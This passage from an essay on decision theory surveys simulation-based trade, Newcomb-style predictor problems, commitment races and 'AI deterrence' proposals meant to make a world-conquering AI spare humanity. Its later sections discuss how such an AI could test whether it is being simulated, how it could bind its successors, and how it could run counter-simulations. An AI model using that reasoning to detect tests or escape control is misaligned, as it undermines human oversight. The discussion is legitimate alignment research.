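Without shared random numbers, some of these outcomes are impossible. In one of their examples, three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they are all honest. A pirate can instead try to run off with 14. The other two can prevent this only if both hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9, so a pirate who always steals ends up with 9. But suppose the first pirate steals at random three-quarters of the time. Each of the others runs separate simulations and sees a theft in at most three-quarters of them. If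 their simulations are independent, both will hire a lawyer only 9/16 of the time. However the others respond, the first pirate averages more than 10.6 pieces, which is better than the 10 he would get if everyone were honest.

In Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), two AI agents instead watch a simulation of their game together before they play. The simulated agents first watch a further simulation, and so on, with a small chance, say 1%, at each level that no further simulation runs. Kovarik and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to playing the game repeatedly without knowing which round will be the last. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and the real game to the last. The agents can sustain cooperation if each threatens to defect after seeing the other defect.

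If there were only one simulation, with no others nested inside it, both agents would still defect, because after watching it they would know that they were real and that nobody would respond to what they did next. The scheme therefore works only if agents cannot tell whether they are simulated. It can also sustain unfair arrangements, such as one in which an agent must accept being cheated whenever the number of nested simulations is divisible by 10.

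### Do imperfect simulations make trade impossible?

Heinen argues that deals of Alexander's kind fail whether the simulations are perfect or imperfect. Heinen treats a perfect simulation of a universe as just like a real one, and Alexander assumes that real universes cannot communicate. An AI therefore couldn't observe its own perfect simulation, which it would need to do to trade.

This argument is mistaken because a simulation can resemble another universe without being cut off from the AI. Two universes cannot communicate if nothing can pass between them, but a simulation runs on the AI's own computer, so the AI can read the results however lifelike they are. As with the two distant calculators, the AI learns about the other universe without receiving any signal from it.

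Heinen also says that observing the simulation would make the AI depart from its original path. This is a fair objection to a simulation that leaves out the effect of the other party's observations. Including that effect brings back the regress, which Oesterheld's program can stop.

The argument about imperfect simulations is that small errors would grow over time until the simulation no longer matched the other universe, and that nobody could detect the mismatch. A small change to Oesterheld's program gives a way to test this. The calculation below is an addition to his work. Suppose that whenever one program simulates another, it gets the result wrong 1% of the time, in either direction. Let x be the chance that a program in the chain cooperates. Then:

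x = ε + (1 − ε) × [0.99x + 0.01(1 − x)]

The table solves this for several values of ε, using the dollar payoffs above.

| ε | Average number of levels | Winnings of a program that always defects, without errors | How often each FairBot cooperates, with 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | $1.03 | 67% |
| 0.05 | 20 | $1.15 | 86% |
| 0.2 | 5 | $1.60 | 96% |
| 0.5 | 2 | $2.50 | 99% |

Heinen is right that errors build up, and they do serious damage in long chains. But a designer can choose a shorter chain, though this gives more to programs that always defect. A trader also needs to predict only one decision, not the whole history of a universe. By the earlier condition for sensitivity, even a deal for half of the later party's gain needs only about 67% accuracy.

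Heinen's other objection is harder to answer. A simple mind that simulates a more complex one falls behind it, so the traders would all have to stay below some limit of complexity. They could agree on this limit only by trading, which is what the limit was supposed to make possible. The objection applies to a human who tries to simulate a far more capable mind step by step, and the coin toss in Oesterheld's program doesn't help there. It doesn't rule out trade between minds that happen to be about equally capable, or trade based on proofs.

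### Paying to simulate

If only one party simulates the other, there is no regress, but the simulation still costs something. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study this case in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*. In their example, Alice has $100,000 in savings, and a company called Bobble offers to have its AI manage them. If the AI is honest, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. If Bobble has told it to cheat, it takes the savings and the profit, $150,000 in all. Alice expects it to cheat, so she turns down the offer.

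Bobble then shares some of the AI's code. For $7,000, Alice can have a programmer run the AI in isolation and see whether it will cheat. If she always did this, Bobble would always be honest, so she could save $7,000 by trusting it blindly. If she always trusted it blindly, Bobble would cheat. In one equilibrium, Alice simulates the AI five times out of six and trusts it blindly otherwise, and Bobble cheats 7% of the time. Their average gains are then:

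- Alice, if she simulates: 0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000 = $16,250
- Alice, if she trusts blindly: 0.93 × $25,000 − 0.07 × $100,000 = $16,250
- Bobble, if it is honest: $25,000
- Bobble, if it cheats: 1/6 × $150,000 = $25,000

Neither Alice nor Bobble can gain by changing strategy, and both do better than they would without a deal. The figures also meet the earlier condition for sensitivity. Once Alice trusts Bobble, cheating is worth six times as much to Bobble as honesty, so she must be at least six times as likely to trust an honest AI as a cheating one. She always trusts an honest AI and trusts a cheating one a sixth of the time.

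When the simulation is cheaper, Bobble cheats less. At a cost of $1,000, it would cheat only 1% of the time. Alice doesn't use the simulation more often when it is cheaper, because how often she has to check depends only on how tempted Bobble is to cheat. If the simulation costs more than $20,000, she never uses it. Even when it is cheap, there is another equilibrium in which Bobble usually cheats and Alice walks away without checking.

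Kovařík and colleagues proved that simulation can benefit both sides across a wide class of games in which the only obstacle is a lack of trust in the simulated party. But in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, simulation helps only the simulator. And if the simulated party can cooperate only while it keeps something private, simulation can leave both sides worse off.

Alice can simulate the AI without being as clever as it is, because she has its code and a computer to run it on. This is an important exception to the claim that a human cannot simulate a far more capable mind. But she is testing an existing AI on a choice it is about to make, and the result is useful only if the AI cannot tell that it is being tested or cannot act on that knowledge. The makers of Soares's boxed AI could also run it, but they need to know what it will do much later, when it may be far more capable,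 and they do not have that later version or a computer that could run it.

#### When the simulated party can toss a coin

An AI might also choose at random in a way that no simulation can predict. Alice could then learn how often it cheats, but not whether it will cheat this time. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can eliminate the benefit of simulating. In its version, Alice deals with a robot owned by Bob. She gains $20,000 if the robot is honest and loses $100,000 if it cheats, and simulating it costs $2,000.

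If the robot is always honest, Bob can replace it with one that cheats 1% of the time, because Alice will still trust it after the simulation. He can keep making it cheat more often until it is honest only 83.3% of the time, when Alice's average gain from trusting it is zero. She has already spent $2,000 on the simulation, so she would have done better not to simulate. Knowing this in advance, she walks away, as she would without a simulator.

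Kovařík and colleagues proved that this kind of simulation cannot help in any game where the simulated party acts after seeing what the simulator has done. A later party that knows it was trusted is in this position. So even a human who could spend resources to simulate Omega might gain nothing if Omega can toss a coin that the simulation can't predict.

The result assumes that after simulating the robot, Alice does whatever is best for her at that point. If she could commit to refusing any robot that is honest less than 95% of the time, Bob would have a reason to submit one that meets her standard. She would then gain $12,000 on average, after paying for the simulation.

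Alice can also do better without a commitment if she has the option of trusting the robot only partly. In another example, partial trust gains her $10,000 if the robot is honest and costs her $25,000 if it cheats. She then prefers full trust only if the robot is honest at least 75/85 of the time (about 88.2%). Bob earns more when she trusts it fully, so he has a reason to keep it honest at least that often. At 88.2%, full trust gains Alice about $5,900 on average, which is more than the simulation costs. But this works only if the robot can't tell partial trust from full trust, and a later party that knows what the earlier one did could tell.

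## Can simulating the predictor be used to exploit it?

A later party with enough computing power could simulate the earlier one. In Newcomb's problem, the agent would run the predictor's program before choosing, and so learn whether the million is in the opaque box. In "agent simulates predictor", a problem that Gary Drescher posed in 2010, an agent that can do this wins $999,000 less than one that can't, although one would expect it to win at least as much.

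### The cost of looking

The predictor in this problem is the weaker party. It can't run the agent's program in full, so it relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions and how much it can compute. The agent follows updateless decision theory (UDT) and has a copy of the predictor's code. The reasoning on the two sides then fits together as follows:

1. The agent runs the predictor's program to the end and learns what is in the box.
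2. Whether the box is full or empty, taking both is better by $1,000, so the agent will take both.
3. The predictor can't run the agent, but it can follow steps 1 and 2, because they lead to the same choice whatever the agent's simulation shows. It therefore leaves the box empty.
4. The agent's simulation shows an empty box, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

An agent too slow to run the predictor would still think of the forecast as depending on its choice, so it would take one box and get $1,000,000.

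A UDT agent falls into this trap even though it leaves the $1,000 behind when it can see the million through a transparent box. When it judges a policy, it sets aside only its observations. The result of a simulation is a calculation, and standard versions of UDT treat calculated results as settled. Once the agent has calculated that the predictor's program leaves the box empty, it cannot suppose that the program would have filled it.

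If the predictor is a human and the agent is Omega, this is close to the sceptic's game in which a human fills the boxes, except that the box is opaque and Omega works out what is in it by simulating the human.

### Trusting the predictor instead of running it

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* formalizes the problem in two ways. In both, each side can in some sense predict the other, but the agent wins the million in only one. Both versions use two sets of axioms: Peano Arithmetic, in which FairBot searched for proofs, and the stronger ZFC, which can prove that Peano Arithmetic is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements.

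In the winning version, Omega searches proofs in Peano Arithmetic, with no limit on their length, for a proof of what the agent will do. It fills the box if it finds a proof that the agent takes one box, and otherwise leaves it empty. The agent searches ZFC proofs up to a fixed length. It looks first for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first action for which it finds such a proof.

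Because ZFC can prove that Peano Arithmetic is sound, the agent can show that if Omega finds a proof of one-boxing, the agent will take one box. It can also show the converse, because its own search ends after a limited number of steps and Peano Arithmetic can therefore prove the outcome step by step. The box is thus full exactly when the agent takes one box, so the agent can prove that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000. As long as ZFC is consistent, the agent will not first find a proof that an action leads to $1,001,000. It therefore takes one box, and Omega, which traces the agent's search, fills that box.

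In the losing version, the two sides swap methods. Omega has the stronger axioms but searches only proofs of limited length, while the agent has Peano Arithmetic and enough time to trace Omega's whole search. If Omega fills the box, the agent can prove that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000. If Omega leaves it empty, the most the agent can prove it will get is $1,000, also by taking both. The agent therefore takes both in either case, Omega finds a short proof of this, and the box stays empty.

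The winning agent has less computing power than Omega but more reason to trust Omega's proofs. A reader of the post suggested that the losing agent may be right to take both boxes, because its axioms don't guarantee that Omega's are consistent. The reader was still worried that the agent can prove that taking one box would lead to nothing but can't prove that it would lead to $1,000,000.

### Doing the opposite of the forecast

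An agent that can run its predictor could also try to prove the forecast wrong, like the contrary person in Scriven's argument. It would take both boxes if it found the million there and only the opaque box if it found that box empty. A weaker predictor can't forecast this agent's choice, so the result depends on what the predictor does without a forecast. Under the rules above, Omega leaves the box empty. The last column of the table shows what would happen if Omega filled it instead.

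| What the agent does after running Omega | Omega fills the box only on proof of one-boxing | Omega fills the box unless it has proof of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box, whatever it finds | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Takes both boxes, whatever it finds | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Takes both if the box is full, one if it is empty | $0 | $1,001,000 |

So a more powerful agent can exploit its predictor, but only if the predictor trusts it by default. If the predictor requires proof, the contrary agent gets less than any other agent in the table.

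### Proposed repairs

The agent would do best by taking one box whatever its simulation shows, but the difficulty is designing an agent that reaches this conclusion by itself. The AI Alignment Forum's reference page *Agent Simulates Predictor* lists several attempts. In Abram Demski's approach, called policy selection, the agent chooses early on a rule for what to do after each possible result of its later calculations. It hasn't yet simulated the predictor, so it still expects the box to be full if its rule is to take one box. It therefore adopts that rule and keeps to it after the simulation. The predictor can follow this short reasoning, so it fills the box.

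For this to work, the agent must have good reason to trust the predictor's accuracy before it has calculated much. It can't get that reason by running the predictor. Past dealings with many similar predictors might provide it, but in a first encounter the agent has only its starting assumptions.

An agent could also limit its own reasoning by searching only short proofs and acting on the first good result. The limit has to leave enough time to find the argument for one-boxing but too little to simulate the predictor, and an agent facing a new problem can't easily know where to set it. A limit could also hurt the agent in most other problems, where thinking for longer helps. The agent loses the million because it acts on the simulation's result. An agent that ran the simulation and ignored the result would do just as well as one that never ran it.

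Other formal versions use oracles to describe the difference in power. An oracle is an imaginary device that instantly determines whether a given program will ever finish running. A second-level oracle can do this even for programs that use an ordinary oracle, so an agent with a second-level oracle can predict a predictor with an ordinary one. This makes the problem precise, but nobody can build an oracle, so a real agent would still have to decide when to stop calculating.

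The Forum's page also lists a post on whether the problem is fair. In this literature, a test is fair if an agent's reward depends on what it does and not on how it decides. Agent simulates predictor seems to meet this standard, since the predictor would fill the box for any agent it could tell was going to take only one box. Nobody has found a general rule for which of its own calculations an agent should act on and which it should disregard. Schwarz's complaint about functional decision theory (FDT) becomes a practical problem here, because the agent has to reason about what would follow if a program it has already run had given a different answer.

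### Cheating with a coin

An agent can also get the better of a predictor without running it, by leaving its choice to chance. The chooser in *Cheating Omega* resolves to toss two quantum coins once the boxes are in place, and to take both boxes only if both coins land tails. Omega can't foresee the tosses. It has to fill the box or leave it empty in advance, and there is a 75% chance that the chooser will take one box, so it fills the box. The chooser then averages

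0.75 × $1,000,000 + 0.25 × $1,001,000 = $1,000,250,

which is $250 more than they would get by always taking one box. If they take both boxes with probability r, they gain $1,000 × r, as long as r stays below one-half. The most they can gain is therefore just under $500.

The trick also works against an imperfect predictor. If Omega reverses its forecast at random 1% of the time, the two-coin strategy averages $990,250, compared with $990,000 for taking one box. If Omega is right only 50.1% of the time, the averages are $501,250 and $501,000. The gain is $250 in each case because the coins don't change how often Omega fills the box. Omega responds to whether one-boxing is more likely than not, so a chooser can take both boxes more often without making Omega less likely to fill the box, as long as the probability of one-boxing stays above 50%. Bob could exploit Alice in the same way with his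 coin-tossing robot.

Nozick's original paper had already ruled this out, as a reader of *Cheating Omega* pointed out. An endnote stipulates that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the chooser to randomize consciously. The two-coin strategy then averages $250, because the opaque box is empty and the chooser collects the other $1,000 a quarter of the time.

Milder rules would be nearly as effective. Another reader proposed that Omega should fill the box only if the chance of one-boxing is above 99.95%, which limits the gain from randomizing to 50 cents. Omega could also randomize, filling the box with the same probability that the chooser will take one box. Each extra percentage point of two-boxing would then cost the chooser $9,990 on average. The essay's author objected that some of these proposals change the game, since Omega is supposed only to predict the choice and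 fill the box accordingly. That objection is fair for the puzzle as usually told, but a predictor that wanted people to take one box would have good reason to adopt such a rule, especially since randomizers lower its accuracy. If everyone used the two-coin strategy, Omega would be right only 75% of the time, and later choosers couldn't tell whether Omega was a poor predictor or earlier choosers had tossed coins.

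Omega must also be unable to predict the coin. A computer's ordinary random numbers come from a formula that Omega could run. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* makes a similar point about people who try to choose at random in their heads. Their choices are far from truly random, but they depend on so much brain activity that only a predictor able to simulate most of it could foresee them. Against such a predictor, someone who mentally "randomizes" and takes both boxes a quarter of the time finds the box empty every time they do. They average $750,250, almost $250,000 less than if they always took one box.

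### Committing before the other side does

An agent that simulates its predictor loses the million because it finds out what the predictor has done and then chooses its best response. The same habit puts an agent at a disadvantage in bargaining. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver throws their steering wheel out of the window, the other can only swerve or crash, so a driver who understands the situation perfectly will swerve and lose.

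Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that a common type of agent will race to make commitments. These agents, which he calls "consequentialists", look only at the expected results of their actions and don't care how their options came about. They are bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and not retaliate. They are also cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. Whichever of two such agents commits first can largely control what the other does.

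An agent counts as first if the other agent learns of its commitment before choosing, and the other agent can learn of it by prediction. An agent that won't exist for a century could therefore be first, if someone alive today predicts what it will insist on and adjusts to that. A weak reasoner can have an advantage here. It can't predict what its opponent will do, so it has nothing to adjust to and simply makes its demand. The stronger reasoner predicts the demand and finds that its best reply is to accept.

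An agent that becomes updateless is still in a commitment race. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making a great many commitments at once, based on whatever the agent believes at the time. An agent that waits to learn more will choose its commitments better, but it may learn of someone else's in the meantime. The agents would be better off if they all learned more first, but each one benefits from committing early. Kokotajlo adds that he once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad he had no way to bind himself.

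A commitment has no effect on someone who doesn't know about it. In a game of chicken, a driver gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel if the other driver is blindfolded. Refusing to simulate another agent gives the same protection as the blindfold, but it also rules out any deal that depends on prediction.

### The rock that demands $9

*LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* gives an extreme example of the advantage of not thinking. Two players each name a whole number of dollars. If the numbers add up to $10 or less, each player gets what they named, and otherwise neither gets anything. An agent that follows a logical decision theory (LDT), such as FDT, can't average more than $5 against another LDT agent, because the two are in the same position. Against a rock with "$9" painted on it, the most the LDT agent can get is $1, so it names $1 and the rock gets $9. The post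 concludes that the rock is more rational than LDT in this game.

Like Soares's cooperate-rock, this rock does the same thing whatever its partner does. That made the cooperate-rock easy to cheat, but this rock is hard to refuse because its fixed move is a demand for a large share rather than an offer of one.

In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky (2016) suggests a defence using the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of $10. A responder might alter its own program so that it accepts only $9. If proposers give in when they see this, every responder has a reason to make the same change, so a proposer should not simply choose the offer that pays it most given the program it sees.

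The same applies to a responder who receives a low offer. Suppose the responder considers $5 each to be fair, perhaps because $5 is the Shapley value, a standard formula that divides a joint gain by what each party contributes. It accepts any offer of $5 or more. If the offer is some smaller amount x, the proposer is trying to keep 10 − x dollars. The responder accepts with a probability p just small enough to make this unprofitable:

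p × (10 − x) < 5, so p < 5/(10 − x).

For an offer of $1, p is just under 5/9, so the proposer averages slightly less than the $5 it would have made from a fair offer.

| Offer | Chance of accepting (just under) | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% (accepts always) | $5 | $5 |
| $4 | 83.3% | just under $5 | $3.33 |
| $3 | 71.4% | just under $5 | $2.14 |
| $2 | 62.5% | just under $5 | $1.25 |
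| $1 | 55.6% | just under $5 | $0.56 |

A responder who refused everything below $5 would also discourage low offers, but it would get nothing whenever it met someone with a slightly different idea of fairness. If it refuses probabilistically instead, it still reaches a deal about five times in six with someone who sincerely thinks they are due $6. Against the $9 rock, this policy lowers the rock's average payoff to just under $5, so the rock no longer does better than an LDT agent would.

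Each refusal costs money, since $1 is better than nothing, so refusing pays only if proposers can foresee it. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* accordingly describes refusing $4 with 17% probability as a way to earn a reputation for following a systematic decision theory, not for being usefully irrational.

Whether to refuse a rock with "$9" painted on it depends on how the number got there. If someone painted it because they expected people to give in, refusing makes painting rocks a bad investment. If the number is an accident, the responder's policy influenced nobody, and refusing four times in nine wastes 44 cents on average. But if responders accept $1 when the number is accidental, people who want $9 will try to make their rocks look accidental. The responder then has to tell deliberate numbers from accidental ones, which is as hard as telling an honest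 party from a cheat.

### When both sides refuse

The proposer can use the same strategy as the responder. If it has irrevocably committed to demanding $9, a responder that learns of this averages $1 by always accepting but only $0.56 by sometimes refusing, so it has a reason to give up its policy. If the proposer instead learns of the responder's policy before committing, it has a reason to ask for only $5. Each side therefore wants the other to adjust. If each commits without knowing of the other's commitment, four deals in nine fail.

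Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody has derived a solution from first principles in any plausible formal system. His proposal requires the responder to already have an idea of what is fair, and reasonable agents may disagree about that. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve early on to punish bullies severely. One considers it bullying to demand more than one's share under the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. Years later, they meet and fight an all-out war.

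The two rules give different splits when, for example, two parties divide $10 but the second can't use more than $5. The Nash solution gives them $5 each, since no other split has a larger product. The first party could get at most $10 and the second at most $5, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two-thirds of its maximum, or $6.67 and $3.33. If each party sincerely insists on the rule that favors it, their demands add up to $11.67. With probabilistic refusal, the second party would accept $3.33 just under three-quarters of the time, so they would lose about a quarter of their deals. They would lose much more in a war, which they avoid only because neither party punishes the other for its demand.

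Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a serious problem. Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, and sufficiently clever agents may find a way to avoid them. But he worries that an AI dealing with other AIs could make a devastating commitment simply by altering its code, and that it would be under pressure to do so early, before it was wise enough to choose well. He doesn't estimate how likely such a conflict is.

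### What a human could use

A human can't simulate Omega because they can't run its program. When the human fills the boxes, a repair such as policy selection could make Omega willing to leave the $1,000 behind. But the human would still leave the box empty unless they could tell that Omega had adopted the repair. Anyone with a quantum coin can randomize, but this gains them less than $500, and nothing under Nozick's rule.

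Probabilistic refusal is more useful, because it works even if the person can't predict Omega, as long as Omega can predict the person. Someone could resolve to roll a ten-sided die whenever they are offered $1 out of $10, and to accept only on a roll of five or less. A proposer who offers $1 then keeps $9 half the time, for an average of $4.50. Omega foresees this and does better by offering $5. This works only if the person really would refuse on a roll of six or more, because Omega will know if they wouldn't.

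The person also needs to know how much is at stake. If Omega is dividing $100 but the person believes it is only $10, Omega can offer $5, which the person will accept as fair, and keep $95. The policy also works only if Omega needs the person's agreement. If Omega can take the money anyway, or find someone else who will accept $1, it has no reason to improve its offer.

In a deal with the past, the human gives first and Omega decides later whether to repay. By then the human has nothing left to withhold. Any leverage has to come earlier, as when the makers of Soares's boxed AI commit to keeping it locked up unless they can verify that it will hand over half the universe. If the AI can't give a proof they can check, the commitment protects them from being cheated but doesn't get them a deal.

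## Can an agent be moved by the chance that it is itself simulated?

Suppose Omega makes its forecast in Newcomb's problem by simulating the chooser. It also seems to the simulated chooser that it is standing in front of two boxes, since otherwise the simulation would predict the real chooser's decision poorly. So anyone who sees the boxes can't be sure whether they are the real chooser or the simulated one.

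This doubt can lead even a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) to take one box. If the chooser is the simulation, Omega hasn't filled the box yet, and choosing one box causes Omega to put the million in. If the chooser is real, the contents are settled and taking one box gives up $1,000. Let q be the chooser's credence that it is the simulation. One-boxing is then better if

q × $1,000,000 > (1 − q) × $1,000,

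which simplifies to q > 1/1001, or just under 0.1%. At even odds, one-boxing is worth $499,500 more than two-boxing, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, point out. They trace the argument to Aaronson in 2005 and the statistician Radford Neal in 2006, among others.

The argument works only if the simulated chooser cares about the real one's money. The simulated chooser never gets to spend anything, because Omega can end the simulation as soon as the chooser answers. Suppose a chooser wants money only for whichever copy is now deciding. If it is the simulation, it gains nothing from either choice, and if it is real, it gains $1,000 by taking both boxes, so it takes both. A chooser who plans to give the money to a real charity doesn't have this problem, because the charity gets the million whether the chooser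 is simulated or real.

The same doubt can affect a later party that seems to know it was trusted. To find out what someone would do on seeing two full transparent boxes, Omega has to show two full boxes to a simulated chooser. Seeing the million therefore doesn't prove that the chooser is real. If the chooser is simulated, leaving the $1,000 behind causes the million to be there for the real chooser. A CDT agent can reason this way without adopting an updateless policy.

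A driver who only reads a hitchhiker's face doesn't simulate a city with a cash machine in it, so a hitchhiker standing at the machine has no obvious reason to suspect they are simulated. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might still identify with an accurate prediction, because the prediction will match whatever the agent does. This is harder to accept, since a forecast written on paper can't see the boxes or be uncertain about where it is.

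### How likely is it that one is the simulation?

Suppose Omega tosses a coin. On heads, it fills the box or leaves it empty at random. On tails, it simulates the chooser and acts on the result. Its forecasts are then right 75% of the time. On heads there is only a real chooser, and on tails there is also a simulated one.

Philosophers disagree about what credence the chooser should have in being simulated. The question has the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which an experimenter wakes someone once or twice depending on a coin toss and erases their memory in between. "Halfers" keep the coin at even odds and give a credence of 1/4 to being the simulation. "Thirders" give more weight to the outcome with more choosers and arrive at 1/3. Both figures are far above 1/1001, so both camps take one box.

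The disagreement matters when Omega seldom simulates anyone. To extend the example, let s be the chance that Omega runs the simulation. For someone choosing a policy in advance, one-boxing is better if s is above 1/1000, which corresponds to the familiar accuracy threshold of 50.05%. A thirder's credence in being simulated is s/(1 + s), and putting this into the inequality above gives the same threshold. A halfer's credence is s/2, so a halfer takes one box only if s is above about 1/500. Between those two values, a halfer who follows CDT takes both boxes and does worse on average.

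Cooper and colleagues show that a generalized form of thirding lets CDT agree with the policy that looked best in advance in a wide range of problems, though CDT may permit other policies too. In one of their examples, a prisoner called Dorothea has a twin who tends to choose as she does. The twin must face the same choice twice, with no memory of the first time. She simulates nobody, but she behaves as if, each time, she ran three simulations of Dorothea and usually copied the majority. If Dorothea treats these six imaginary simulations as places she might be, her credence that she is the real Dorothea is only 1/7.

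The method requires that the other party's behavior never jumps as the agent's probabilities of choosing each action change. In some problems with jumps, no reasonable way of assigning credences about being simulated always leads CDT to the best policy. An Omega that fills the box whenever one-boxing is more likely than not has a jump at 50%, so an agent can cheat it with two quantum coins.

### Leaving the simulation to more capable successors

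The human who needs the deal doesn't have to be the simulator, so the deal could work even if the sceptic is right that a human can't simulate a far more capable mind. If humanity eventually has a friendly superintelligence, that superintelligence could simulate less capable AIs, including ones like an AI that might take over our world. An AI that did take over would then have to consider whether it was in one of these simulations.

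Rolf Nelson proposed this in 2007 and called it "AI deterrence". Although the name implies a threat, his later list of possible failures, *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), also discusses benefits for an AI that complies. In 2007 he also suggested that people make an "Open Promise" to ask a friendly superintelligence, once one exists, which promise they would have done best to make earlier, and then to keep that one. Keeping it could take no more than about one part in 100,000 of their resources, and having made it would have to improve humanity's prospects by at least the same proportion, for example by lowering a 50% chance of destruction to just under 49.9995%.

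Nelson later found a precedent in a 2004 paper by the philosopher Adam Elga about a villain, Dr. Evil, who learns that someone has made an exact duplicate of him. Elga concluded that the possibility that he is the duplicate should deter Dr. Evil, though Elga was not entirely comfortable with this. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) briefly discusses a similar idea, "anthropic capture", in which an AI that may be in a simulation tries to please whoever might be running it. *Message to Any Future AI* takes up Nelson's idea and addresses the AI directly. It argues that the AI is probably in a test with an unknown number of nested simulations, so an AI that broke out of one couldn't conclude that it had reached the real world.

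The most detailed offer comes from David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). If humans succeed in building a friendly superintelligence, Matolcsi wants them to simulate many societies that are about to build an AI. The simulations need to fool only a young AI that is just clever enough to take over the world. If computer simulations weren't convincing enough, humans could use physical planets surrounded by fake stars.

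To earn a reward, an AI that takes over one of these worlds must prevent other dangerous AIs, leave people free on Earth, and change its own code so that it will never harm them. It must make this change before it becomes clever enough to work out whether it is in a simulation. The simulators then reveal themselves and give it 10 planets in the real universe. An AI that harms people, or starts testing whether its world is real, gets at most a computer to run on. Matolcsi would give fewer planets to an AI that killed people during the takeover, but would still give it two if some of humanity survived in freedom.

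Unlike the simulated chooser in Newcomb's problem, this AI itself receives the reward, so it doesn't need to care about a real copy. But it does need to want planets outside the world it knows.

### When the offer is worth taking

Let r be the AI's credence that it is in one of Matolcsi's simulations. If it spares Earth, it gains 10 planets if it is in a simulation and gives up one planet if it isn't. The offer is worth taking if 10r > 1 − r, or r > 1/11 (about 9%). This assumes that the AI values all planets equally, that sparing Earth means giving up exactly one planet, that the simulators always deliver the reward, and that a simulated AI that refuses gets nothing it values.

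Humans could raise r by running more simulations. But if they have a fixed number of planets to give away, more simulations mean a smaller payment for each AI. Let h be the share of comparable worlds in which humans succeed, B the total number of planets they pay out in each of those worlds, N the number of simulations they run there, and c the cost of sparing Earth. If the AI gives equal weight to every situation it might be in, the odds that it is simulated are hN to 1 − h. A simulated AI receives B/N planets, so N cancels out and the offer is worth taking if

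h × B > (1 − h) × c.

The AI may lose much more than one planet by leaving people alive, because doing so could slow its expansion into space. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about one part in five billion of the reachable universe permanently out of reach. Matolcsi allows for a loss of up to one part in 100 million, in case aliens are expanding towards us. The table applies the formula to both losses. The total offered in return has to exceed the amount shown.

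| Share of worlds where humans succeed | If sparing Earth costs one planet | If it costs a hundred-millionth of all resources |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 planet | 1 part in 100 million |
| 10% | 9 planets | 9 parts in 100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 planets | About 1 part in 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | About a billion planets | 10 times everything the humans have |

The offer requires few resources unless humans almost never succeed in building a friendly AI, and it can't help at all if they never do. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, commented under the post that such arguments only multiply whatever chance people already have of succeeding.

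The number of simulations does matter to an AI that mainly wants to survive, because keeping each simulated copy running takes few resources. Matolcsi wants to run many simulations partly for this reason, and partly because the first AI to take over may not weigh probabilities and payoffs as neatly as in the formula.

### Could the AI find out where it is?

Soares had already argued against offers of this kind in his essay on decision theory, which features a boxed paperclip AI. One of his objections is that an AI could recognize the real world by its computing power. If the AI can solve enough problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as factoring very large numbers, its world must contain a great deal of computing power. The AI could also make extraordinarily clever stock trades and watch the market's response, which might be very hard to fake without simulating a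 large number of human brains.

Matolcsi agrees that this is a good objection to simulations run by present-day humans. It is much weaker against a civilization with the resources of many galaxies, which could also tamper with the AI's senses or even its reasoning. The offer also discourages the AI from checking, because running a test is the same gamble as harming people. The AI saves one planet if it finds that its world is real, but forfeits ten if the world is simulated.

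The AI might still learn the answer without looking for it. It would also have to bind itself and all its successors before it knew very much. Matolcsi concedes that binding them may take a long time, since the AI would in effect have to solve the problem of controlling a more capable AI. He expects it to want to solve that problem anyway before it builds a successor.

### What would the simulators reward?

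Soares also asks why simulators would reward kindness to humans. They might instead reward an AI for pursuing its own goals skilfully, or for filling the universe with tiny corkscrews. If every kind of behavior is equally likely to earn a reward, the possibility of being simulated gives the AI no reason to change what it does.

Matolcsi replies that the descendants of a species like ours are the most obvious candidates to simulate this moment in history. He published the offer partly to give a future AI evidence that some people would want to reward it. This makes kindness more likely to earn a reward than corkscrews, though nobody can say by how much. Nelson's 2012 list of ways the plan could fail includes the possibility that other arguments about simulation outweigh this one.

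Lucius Bushnaq, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in the comments on Matolcsi's post that an AI that had already taken over could also run simulations. Suppose humans win in one world in 1,000 and run a million simulations there. An AI that wins in the other 999 would need about 100,000 simulations in each to make its younger self 99% confident that no human is watching. Matolcsi answered that rewarding the simulated AIs takes more resources than simulating them. Some people would give up far more than one planet to save Earth, and an AI that values all planets equally would not offer more than they would. It would also already own any planets it gave to its younger copies.

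Bushnaq argues more generally that simulations shouldn't improve the humans' bargaining position. If they would win a fight for the universe with probability p, they can expect a settlement worth roughly p, however many simulations they promise. This is consistent with the formula above, because the total resources the humans can hand over are limited by how often they win and how much they then own. Ryan Greenblatt replied that even a hundred-millionth of the expected resources should be enough to keep people alive.

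#### Paying the AI with its own planets

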